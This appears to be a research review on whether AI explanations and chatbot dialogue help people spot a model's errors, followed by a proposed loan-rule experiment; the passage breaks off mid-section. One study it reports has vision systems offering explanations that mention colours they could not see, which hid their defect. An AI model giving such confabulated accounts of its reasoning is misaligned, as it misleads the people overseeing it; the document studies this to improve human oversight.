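Recognising a wrong answer should be easier than predicting one, because the person already knows what the model said. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and most were too hard for participants to answer alone.

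The researchers measured how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

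Longer explanations made people more confident but no more discerning. Their discernment score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting errors in it.

The phrases did help when they were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and found that people's estimates for these were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the subject well enough to correct it.

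Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave several AI systems a defect that an explanation might have exposed. The systems answered questions about pictures, such as what season it was or whether there were more yellow objects than metal ones. For half of the items, the researchers secretly removed the colour from the picture before the system processed it, while participants always saw the picture in colour. Eighty participants saw only the system's answers, and another 80 also saw its explanations. For each item, both groups rated whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials and understand the scene.

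The researchers chose items that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey, so the missing colour had caused every error. They expected explanations to lower the ratings for colour or at least not to raise them. These are the average ratings for the grey pictures, from 1 to 5, across the systems and sets of pictures:

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
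| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Overall scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| General competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for the ability the systems had lost. They often mentioned colours that the systems could not have seen. One system, given a grey picture of a park, answered that it was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably guessed that trees are green, which hid the defect.

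The explanations did make colour stand out slightly more as the weakest of the four abilities. Participants rated it about 0.26 points below the average of the other three without explanations, and about 0.37 points below with them. So they may have learned a little about which ability was missing while coming to overrate all four. They also saw a mixture of systems, with and without the defect, so they had little chance to learn how any one system behaved. The systems were small and trained to imitate explanations written by people, so a current model's explanation might mention that the picture is grey.

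Explanations can help people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate to an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites work by von Zahn and co-workers that found this. Koch attributes the benefit to explanations that show how the model's reasoning differs from the person's.

### A chatbot and a faulty bike-rental model

None of these experiments let people question the explanation. The conversation experiments by Zhang and colleagues did, but they asked people to pick the most accurate of three classifiers, which doesn't require knowing where any of them fails. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test, a preliminary study with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions.

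The participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using features such as temperature, wind speed, time of day and season. They had help from an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can see everything it has learned about wind by looking at one curve. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130 and produced some strange curves, including one in which strong winds increased predicted rentals.

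This is a good task for testing explanations because most people already know roughly what the right answer is. They know that cycling in a gale is unpleasant, so if they learn how wind affects the model's predictions, they can work out where those predictions will be wrong.

Everyone first worked through 16 learning cases, half of which the model predicted well and half badly. In each case, they saw the model's prediction and its curves, made their own prediction, and then learned the true number. One group could question a chatbot, built on an OpenAI language model, that had access to the bike-rental model. The other could consult written questions and answers covering the topics the chatbot was designed to handle and common questions from a pretest.

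Participants then predicted rentals for new cases, for a bonus, without feedback or either form of assistance. Afterward, they took two tests of eight questions each. In the model-understanding test, they chose from five options to describe how the model behaved. In the error-identification test, they chose from six options to identify the range of a feature, such as wind speed, where the model was badly wrong. The researchers determined the right answers by comparing the faulty model with one trained on all the data.

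| | Chatbot | Written questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error identification | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 (guessing) |
| Model understanding | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 (guessing) |
| Average prediction error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (the model) |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. On the error-identification test, the chatbot group scored about a quarter of a question higher, and both groups missed roughly two thirds of the questions.

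Overall, participants predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99.31 bikes against the model's 120.56. This shows that they could improve on a faulty model, but not that they knew where it was faulty. Someone who averaged the model's prediction with a sensible guess would often beat the model too, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Kruschel and colleagues also say they can't tell whether participants understood the model, relied on what they knew about cycling or picked up rules that worked for this task.

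They add that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect was so small. The data don't support this. With about 21 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that would be a very large effect for a chatbot. The observed difference in error identification was about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the chatbot may have done moderate harm, made no difference or helped a great deal. Even if it truly improved scores by half a standard deviation, a study this small would show a difference of 0.2 or less about 15% of the time.

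Participants also made only modest use of the help offered, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The experiment therefore compared having a chatbot available with having written answers available, and it provides weaker evidence about what people would learn from a long conversation. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that people had too little incentive to ask questions, that the task was too simple to prompt any, or that they had already learned enough from the model's curves.

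The study also had no group that worked without assistance. Both groups identified errors about twice as often as guessing would, but everyone had seen the model's curves and learned the true numbers for 16 cases. People given only the curves and those numbers might have done just as well, in which case neither the chatbot nor the written answers taught anyone where the model fails. The researchers plan to include such a group in their full study.

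## Which forms of dialogue correct misunderstandings?

The bike-rental chatbot only answered users' questions. That helps people who know what they are missing, but someone who has misread an explanation usually doesn't know it. To correct a misunderstanding, the explainer has to find out what the person believes, show that the explanation doesn't support it, and offer a better interpretation.

### Nine people and a declined application

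Xuan and colleagues designed the Explanation Navigator after interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. "Alex" wanted a higher card limit and needed a score of 50 out of 100, but a model had given him 31. The nine studied three explanations of that score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one applicant's predicted score would change if only one factor changed.

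For each explanation, the interviewer asked which three factors affected the score most, whether a particular factor helped or hurt, whether the score would rise or fall if a factor increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation answers all four questions, but people rarely said that a question couldn't be answered from the explanation.

In a typical mistake, one participant saw that the feature attribution showed three factors lowering Alex's score and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But one of the model's six factors is the share of available credit that the applicant has already used. If Alex had used 90% of his and this lowered his score by eight points, the participant's reasoning would imply that he should borrow more. The attribution compares Alex with an average applicant and doesn't show how his score would change if his values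 changed. Finding that out requires running the model again with a different value, which is how the ICE curves are made.

Four of the nine made this mistake. Seven assumed that the factors in the smallest counterfactual change must have mattered most to the original score. All nine ranked the factors by the steepness or shape of their ICE curves. A steep curve for on-time payments means that Alex's score would change a lot if he paid more reliably. But if his payment record is about average, it may have done little to pull his score below the average.

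Xuan and colleagues even accepted one doubtful inference as sound. To work out how Alex could reach 50, all nine participants read the effects of changing several factors from separate curves and combined them. Each curve holds the other factors fixed, so the total can be wrong if the factors interact, as they can in the study's neural network.

Some people may have offered their best guess because an interviewer who asks which three factors mattered most implies that there is an answer. But that can't fully account for their answers, because in the later experiment people could choose "cannot tell from this explanation", and most of those who saw only the explanation didn't choose it when they should have.

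The interviewer then showed all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. People tended to settle on a favourite explanation and use it for every question. One participant had used the ICE curves to rank the factors, saw that the feature attribution seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves could be used for ranking. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it.

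An ordinary chatbot, which matched each question to a suitable explanation, did not reliably help either. One person read the feature attribution and still believed that the factors in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had answered the question without saying why the counterfactual couldn't answer it. The interviews show that a person can keep such a mistaken belief after getting a correct answer, but Xuan and colleagues don't report how many of the nine did so at this stage.

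### Stating the limit and filling the gap

Teachers face the same problem with misconceptions in science. Xuan and colleagues drew on research into refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say why it is wrong and give the correct account. Students learn more from these than from the correct account alone. The Explanation Navigator applies the idea to an explanation's scope. Suppose Alex is looking at his ICE curves and asks which factor hurt him most:

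1. **Detect the question.** The system works out that he wants to rank the factors behind his current score.
2. **Check it against the explanation's scope.** It compares this with a stored description of what ICE curves are for, how they are made and what they can't support.
3. **State the limit.** It tells him that each curve tests one factor at a time, so the curves can't rank the factors.
4. **Offer a suitable explanation.** It produces a feature attribution and says why this one answers his question.

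If the curves do answer the question, the system skips the last two steps. Xuan and colleagues wrote the stored descriptions themselves and included mistakes they had seen in the interviews, so the system doesn't rely on the language model (GPT-5.1) for the limits of each method. The system mentions only the limit that matters for the question. The researchers thought a full list would leave readers to work out which ones applied, though they didn't test such a list.

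### The experiment with 316 people

Each participant studied either feature attributions or ICE curves for two applicants. A third saw only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. Another third talked to a chatbot that stated limits but offered no further explanations, and the rest used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four questions, and the correct choice for the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

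| Share of questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature attribution** | | | |
| The 4 it answers | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| The 6 it leaves open | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| All 10, as reported | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| **ICE curves** | | | |
| The 6 they leave open | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| All 10, as reported | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

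Two of the reported totals for feature attribution don't match the separate scores, which give 44.3% for the explanation alone and 71.6% for the full Navigator. The overall gain is about 27 points either way, but if the separate scores are right, stating limits accounts for 17 of those points rather than 12.

"Cannot tell" was the right answer to six questions in ten, so someone who always chose it would score 60%. Users of the chatbot that only stated limits scored barely above that with feature attributions and below it with ICE curves. Users of the full Navigator had learned to distinguish the questions that the explanation answered from those it didn't. They did about 13 points better on the questions it did answer, with both kinds of explanation, and they should have done worse on these if the chatbot had just made them more inclined to choose "cannot tell".

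It is less clear how much of this is due to the chatbot. The researchers asked people in the chatbot groups to find out what the explanation could and couldn't tell them, and suggested questions to ask. One was whether the explanation shows which factors matter for this applicant or for everyone, which is very close to a question on the test. People who saw only the explanation didn't get these instructions and spent about six minutes less on the study. A written page listing the explanation's limits, with the same instructions and time, might have taught them as much.

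The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since their users had the same instructions and spent almost the same amount of time. On the questions the explanation left unanswered, adding a suitable explanation raised scores by 16 points for feature attributions and 26 for ICE curves. This is a little surprising, because the added explanation provides no new information about the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing the two side by side makes it clear how they differ.

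The experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, which offers a suitable explanation without stating the limit. The researchers left this group out because the approach had failed in the interviews, but individual interviews with nine people are weak grounds for ruling it out. The experiment therefore shows that adding a suitable explanation to a stated limit helps, but it doesn't test whether stating the limit improves on a suitable explanation alone. That is the central claim of the refutation approach, and it still rests on the interviews.

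The test also measured how well people understood the explanation rather than how well they could predict the model. Suppose Alex's chart is a feature attribution and the question is whether his score would rise if he paid on time more often. The correct choice is "cannot tell from this explanation". Anyone with common sense would guess that the score would rise, and would probably be right about the model, but that answer counts as wrong on the test. Knowing the limits of an explanation should make people less likely to overrate what they know, but participants did not predict the model's outputs from their own knowledge or estimate their own scores. They did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand after using either chatbot.

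The Navigator can also correct a misunderstanding only if it shows up in a question, and the loan applicant's assumption about balances above $14,000 may never show up in one.

### Making people think first

Other remedies are meant to change how people read an explanation rather than its content. One of these, cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements.

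Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers analysed these three forcing designs as one group, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences.

| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
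| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | (no AI) | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on those meals. Forcing made no difference to the overall share of right answers across all meals. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. So forcing seems to have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A hospital or a bank might still want forcing if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

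In the version with a button, part of the benefit may also have come from people who never clicked it. They couldn't be misled, but they also learned nothing about the AI.

People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its chat interface by user ratings could therefore choose the one that leaves people most exposed to the AI's errors.

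Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. The advantage for people high in the trait appears when the measure also counts whether they picked the best replacement, which few people managed in any group. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

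Designers can also hold back part of the explanation, so that people have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations may have helped more because they made checking easy. Someone who can see the whole proposed route only has to add up the distances, and leaving out part of it adds work without exposing the error. Holding back information may be more useful when a full explanation is persuasive but hard to check, though these tasks couldn't show that.

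A third approach turns the explanation into a question. A system might ask whether one case is enough to prove a rule, instead of saying that the argument fails because it isn't. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who received questions spotted flawed statements significantly better than those who received explanations or no feedback. However, the system was always correct, so each question pointed people towards a real flaw. A model that makes mistakes could send people looking for a flaw that isn't there, and the experiment didn't test how they would handle that.

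All three approaches address how people judge an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision, when people also need help weighing the alternatives. Providing that help isn't easy either. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people whose chat asked them to check their own reasons were about as likely to accept wrong advice as people who used the ordinary chat.

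### Adapting to how much people trust the model

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried challenging people who trusted an AI's advice too much and encouraging those who trusted it too little. Lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 30 cases per person. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

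Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. Those who disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or higher. In between, it gave no reasons. They first tested this with a simulated AI and then with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on the science questions:

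| When people disagreed with the language model | No reasons | Reasons adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: rejected its right answers | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: accepted its wrong answers | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: final answer right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the experiments with the simulated AI, showing people reasons against its answer when their trust was high made their final answers more accurate, so they can't have rejected good advice as readily as bad. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also helped, but a ten-second "AI is thinking" message at low trust did not.

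Showing the same kind of reasons every time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate overall, and always showing counterarguments from an overconfident AI left highly trusting lay people worse off than showing no reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading arguments that always appear. If so, adding "but I could be wrong" to every chatbot reply would soon have no effect.

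These results come from groups of only 20 to 30 people. With the simulated AI, adapted reasons also helped in nearly all comparisons that covered disagreements at every level of trust. But the researchers tested statistical significance only at moments of low or high trust. The reasons people had already seen may have changed how often they reached those moments and on which cases, so the groups compared may have differed. The method also needs people to report their trust after every case. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar signs, they often missed the moments when it was high or low. People in the study also learned the right answer after each case, while a loan officer may have to wait years for it.

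Trust is also only a rough indicator of what someone has misunderstood. One applicant might trust the bank's model fully and understand it correctly, while another might trust it moderately and wrongly believe that she should borrow more. General doubts about the model would not correct the second applicant's mistake, but the Navigator could address it if she asked.

It is also unclear how long these benefits last. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mainly tested such strategies within a single session. The Navigator's users took their test minutes after the conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study of news judgements, found that conversations corrected particular false beliefs without making people better at spotting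 new ones.

### Asking people to explain the model back

A chatbot could find unspoken misunderstandings by asking people to explain the model in their own words. If the loan applicant writes that she will get the loan once she has more than $14,000, the chatbot can tell her that the counterfactual covers only her present circumstances, then run the model with the salary and age she will have in two years. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, explored a related design for decisions, in which the AI's output builds on the reasons people give for their choices.

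Asking people to explain a model probably isn't enough to correct their misunderstandings. In Chromik and colleagues' study, people who made an effort to write out how a loan model worked became less sure that they understood it, but nobody measured whether they understood it better. The Navigator interviews are stronger evidence. After every answer, the interviewer asked people how they had reached it, and they described their false assumptions without noticing anything wrong. The researchers recognised these assumptions as false because they knew what the explanations could support. Like the researchers, a chatbot would have to recognise the false assumption and respond to it.

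Correcting someone's loose description of a whole model is harder than answering a single question, because there is more room for error. The Navigator picked the appropriate tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that Xuan and colleagues checked. If a chatbot wrongly corrects a true belief, it creates a new misunderstanding. People can also fail to describe what they know. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with hidden peaks and valleys, this happened to nearly half of those who predicted the AI well from fully correct explanations.

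The chatbot could avoid some of these problems by also asking for a prediction. Before rerunning the application with a balance of $15,000 and an age of 34, it could ask the applicant what decision she expects. It could then compare her prediction with the model's decision to find out whether she is wrong, without having to interpret her explanation. If the two differ, her explanation helps to show why.

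## How should an experiment test whether dialogue improves the prediction of failures?

The bike-rental study by Kruschel and colleagues came closest to testing whether a chatbot helps people find a model's mistakes, but it was so small that it could detect only a very large benefit. The stronger test proposed below combines elements of earlier studies with a few new elements. Its worked examples use invented numbers.

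### The task

Participants act as loan officers at a bank with written lending rules. One rule might be that an applicant's monthly debt payments can't exceed 36% of their income. A language model reads each application and decides whether it meets the rules. Participants see the application but not the model's decision, and estimate how likely that decision is to be wrong. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) used the same basic test, in which people guessed whether an AI called Vicki would correctly answer a question about a picture, without seeing its answer.

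Checking applications against rules suits this experiment better than predicting repayment. Each application has a definite right answer that researchers can know without waiting years, and a wrong decision is the model's mistake rather than bad luck. The model also has to make enough mistakes to study. A small open model would probably make enough, and researchers can keep a copy of it so that its developer can't change it during the study.

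Some of the model's mistakes must follow a pattern, such as missing any debt that an applicant mentions only in the cover letter. If the mistakes were random, no explanation could help people predict them, and a study that found no benefit from dialogue wouldn't show whether dialogue can help. Researchers can check for a pattern in advance by training a simple program on the material that participants will see, as Chen and colleagues did for other tasks. If the program can't predict the model's mistakes on new applications, people may not be able to either.

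### Four groups

Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. Everyone studies the same 20 practice applications, along with the model's decision and the right decision for each. If the model is normally wrong 30% of the time, it should be wrong on six of the 20. The groups differ in what they get besides these examples:

- **Examples only:** nothing else.
- **Report:** a written explanation of the 20 decisions, including how some of them would have changed if the application had been different.
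- **Dialogue:** a chatbot that answers questions about the same decisions, using the same facts.
- **Sham dialogue:** an equally long conversation with a chatbot that gives no information about this model.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Report against examples only | The content of the explanation |
| Dialogue against report | Asking questions, with content and time held equal |
| Dialogue against sham dialogue | The information about this model, with the experience of chatting held equal |
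| Sham dialogue against examples only | The experience of chatting |

The main comparison, between dialogue and report, works only if the report contains what the chatbot can tell people. Researchers can run pilot conversations, collect the questions and write the answers into the report. If the chatbot can rerun the model on edited applications, researchers can run the most requested edits in advance, print the results in the report and limit the chatbot to those edits. This limit removes a real advantage of chatbots, because people can no longer test ideas nobody anticipated. A fifth group with an unrestricted chatbot would show how much testing such ideas helps.

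The examples-only group is necessary because people may learn where a model fails just by watching it. They probably won't learn everything this way, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people who had watched an AI perform still had an incomplete picture of it, particularly of its strengths and weaknesses.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 participants, split into three similar groups, to choose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension to get the most money. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages after answering. One group saw nothing more, another also got explanations that added no new information, and the third got informative explanations. All three groups then took a test without help.

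People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors on the test than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who had read none was less clear (p = 0.07), although they earned significantly higher bonuses than both other groups. A study that compared only informative and empty explanations would have made the benefit look more certain than it was. Participants found informative and empty explanations equally satisfying.

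### A conversation that explains nothing

A sham treatment resembles the real one but lacks the part that is supposed to work, like a sugar pill in a drug trial. In one study reviewed in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people got buttons that supposedly controlled their social media content but did nothing, and still felt more in control and trusted the system more. The paper distinguishes studies that compare a sham with no treatment from studies that compare it with a working system, and the proposed experiment makes both comparisons.

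*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy in any of five experiments. A placebo test suggested that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident. When the program received unusual inputs, the explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. Because the judges were language models, these results are a reason to run a test on people, but can't replace one.

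Experiments on conspiracy theories already use sham conversations. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 789 Americans discussed their belief with a language model, discussed something irrelevant with it, or read a fact sheet. The US anti-hate organisation ADL reports a similar trial with 1,224 people, in which the control group talked with the model about the benefits or drawbacks of working from home.

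A chat about working from home takes as long as a real explanation, but nobody would mistake it for one, so it can't show whether people overrate their understanding because they feel that someone has explained the model to them. An earlier chess experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had a related problem. Its empty explanations satisfied people as much as informative ones, but not significantly more than no explanation at all. The paper suggests making the experience more similar across groups.

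In the loan experiment, the sham chatbot should therefore talk about AI and lending. If a participant asks why the model rejected someone, the chatbot can restate the facts in the application and add that language models learn from large amounts of text and can take many details into account. These statements are true but don't help anyone predict this particular model's decisions. The replies should be about as long as the real chatbot's, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can raise confidence by themselves.

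Researchers need to run a pilot to check that the sham conversation is both uninformative and believable. People who have had the sham conversation should predict failures no better than people who have seen only the examples. If participants realise that the chatbot is avoiding their questions, they may become annoyed or suspicious, which would make the real dialogue look better than it should. Researchers should tell participants about the sham at the end of the study.

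### Handling unequal time

Chatting can take much longer than using a dashboard, as it did in He and colleagues' loan experiment. The simplest way to keep the time equal is to give every group 25 minutes for the learning phase and not let anyone move on early. People who finish reading the report can reread it, and the examples-only group can go back over the applications.

Some people will stop paying attention before the time is up, so researchers should also record how long each person is active. But they shouldn't control for active time when they compare the groups. If the chatbot keeps people interested for longer, the extra study is one of its effects, and adjusting for it would hide part of the benefit. The people who choose to keep studying are also likely to be more motivated than the rest, so the adjustment could introduce bias.

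Giving every participant exactly 25 minutes tests whether dialogue is a better use of the same time. A bank might also want to know what happens when its staff can stop whenever they like, but that would take a separate experiment.

### Test items that make guessing by difficulty useless

People tend to assume that a model fails where a person would, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT and maths problems. If the model in the loan experiment failed on applications that people find hard, participants could score well by relying on this assumption, without learning anything about the model.

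The test should therefore cross human difficulty with the model's success. Dreyfuss and Raux measured difficulty as the share of people who got a problem wrong, and researchers can do the same by having about 50 other people judge each application without AI. Every participant then gets 40 applications:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 10 | 10 |
| **Hard for people** | 10 | 10 |

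An easy application that the model gets wrong might mention an unpaid debt in the last line of the cover letter. A hard one that it gets right might list eleven monthly payments that people tend to add up wrong. Someone who predicts failure on every hard application and success on every easy one will be right on 20 of the 40, no better than chance. The practice examples should be balanced too, with three of the six mistakes on easy applications and three on hard ones.

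The crossed test also measures how strongly people judge the model by human standards. The measure is the average probability of failure they give for hard applications minus the average for easy ones. The difference may be larger in the dialogue group, since Dreyfuss and Raux found that people made worse decisions about when to use an AI if it had humanlike features.

But the habit may not be equally strong everywhere. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and the others bid 25 cents, but the difference was not significant.

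The 40 test applications must be new to participants, unlike those in Mindlin and colleagues' final test, which people had already seen in the first test. They also shouldn't be near copies of the practice examples. Each participant's 40 can come from a pool of 160, with 40 in each cell of the table, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd applications. Steyvers and colleagues similarly gave each participant 40 questions from a pool of more than 300.

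Participants should know that the model fails on half of the test applications. Otherwise, someone who has correctly learned that it normally fails on 30% of applications will underestimate the probability of failure in this test. Kruschel and colleagues suspect that the even split of good and bad predictions in their own study may have distorted people's view of the model's reliability.

People can probably judge no more than about 40 items with care. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with an AI's help. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, the time per biography trended down from about 24 seconds to about 10, and people accepted more of the AI's mistakes as they went on. If most of the model's failures came late in the loan test, participants might miss them simply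 because they were tired. Researchers can prevent this by dividing the test into five blocks of eight, each with two applications from every cell, and shuffling the order.

### Removing the explainer and testing again later

During the test, participants can't see the chatbot, the report or the practice examples. Otherwise the test would measure how well they can look things up.

Participants should also take a second test about ten days later, with 40 other applications from the pool. Right after the conversation, they may remember what the chatbot told them about a certain debt, but they may forget it by the following week. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied whether conversations with GPT-4 Turbo can weaken conspiracy beliefs, and retested people after ten days and again after two months. Participants in the loan experiment shouldn't learn their scores until after the second test,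 because the feedback would teach them about the model and correct their confidence.

### Freezing the model and sampling its answers

A language model can give different answers to the same application, so one wrong answer doesn't establish that the model fails on it. Researchers should keep the model's version, instructions and settings the same and run it on every application 20 times. An application counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong at least 18 times and as a success if it gets it right at least 18 times.

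Some applications will pass this check by luck. To catch most of them, researchers can do a second set of 20 runs after the selection and drop any applications that no longer qualify.

This selection leaves out applications on which the model is wrong only some of the time, so the results would apply only to failures that happen nearly every time. Occasional failures may be common in practice, but including them would make the test much noisier. If the model fails on an application 30% of the time, even someone who knows that rate can't tell whether it will fail on a particular run.

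### Scoring the predictions

For each application, participants first say whether the model will be right or wrong, and then give the probability that it will be wrong. The Brier score is the average squared distance between these probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of failure, and *y* is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% is off by 0.5 on every application, so their score is 0.5² = 0.25. Now suppose someone says 70% for each of the 20 failures and 40% for each of the 20 successes. Each failure contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each success contributes 0.4² = 0.16. Because there are equal numbers of each, the score is the average of the two, 0.125.

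The Brier score also works well as the basis for a bonus. If the true chance of failure is *f*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *f*, so people earn the most by stating what they believe. The bids that Anthis and colleagues used are another way to measure beliefs, but people who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid only 27 cents for a chance at 50, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt.

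A poor Brier score can mean that someone doesn't know where the model fails, or that they know something but state it with too much confidence. Discrimination, the score Steyvers and colleagues used, measures only how well someone can tell failures from successes. In this experiment, it is how often a person gives a randomly chosen failure a higher probability of failing than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

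Here are four possible participants. The last two each misjudge the same six failures and six successes:

| Stated probability of failure | Brier score | Discrimination | Expected number right | Actual number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 (on average) |
| 70% or 40%, no mistakes | 0.125 | 1.00 | 26 | 40 |
| 70% or 40%, 12 mistakes | 0.215 | 0.70 | 26 | 28 |
| 95% or 5%, 12 mistakes | 0.273 | 0.70 | 38 | 28 |

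The third and fourth people know the same amount about the model and have identical discrimination, but the fourth is so overconfident that their Brier score is worse than that of someone who always says 50%. If talking to a chatbot made the third person predict like the fourth, it would have increased their illusion of understanding without teaching them anything about the model.

### Measuring the illusion

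The expected numbers in the table come from people's own probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 70% would predict failure and expect a 70% chance of being right, while someone who puts it at 40% would predict success and expect a 60% chance. Adding up a person's chances of being right over 40 applications gives the number they implicitly expect to get right.

Researchers should also ask directly. After the learning phase, participants see two sample items and guess how many of the 40 they will get right. The illusion is this guess minus the actual number. Suppose the averages are as follows:

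| | Expected | Actual | Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 32 | 26 | 6 |

Compared with the report, dialogue added one item of understanding and three items of illusion.

Steyvers and colleagues used another measure, expected calibration error, which sorts people's probabilities into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and averages the gaps between the stated probabilities and the actual rates. But it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and the researchers had too few answers per person to calculate it for individuals. The illusion score distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence and can be calculated for individuals from fewer answers.

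### How many people?

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

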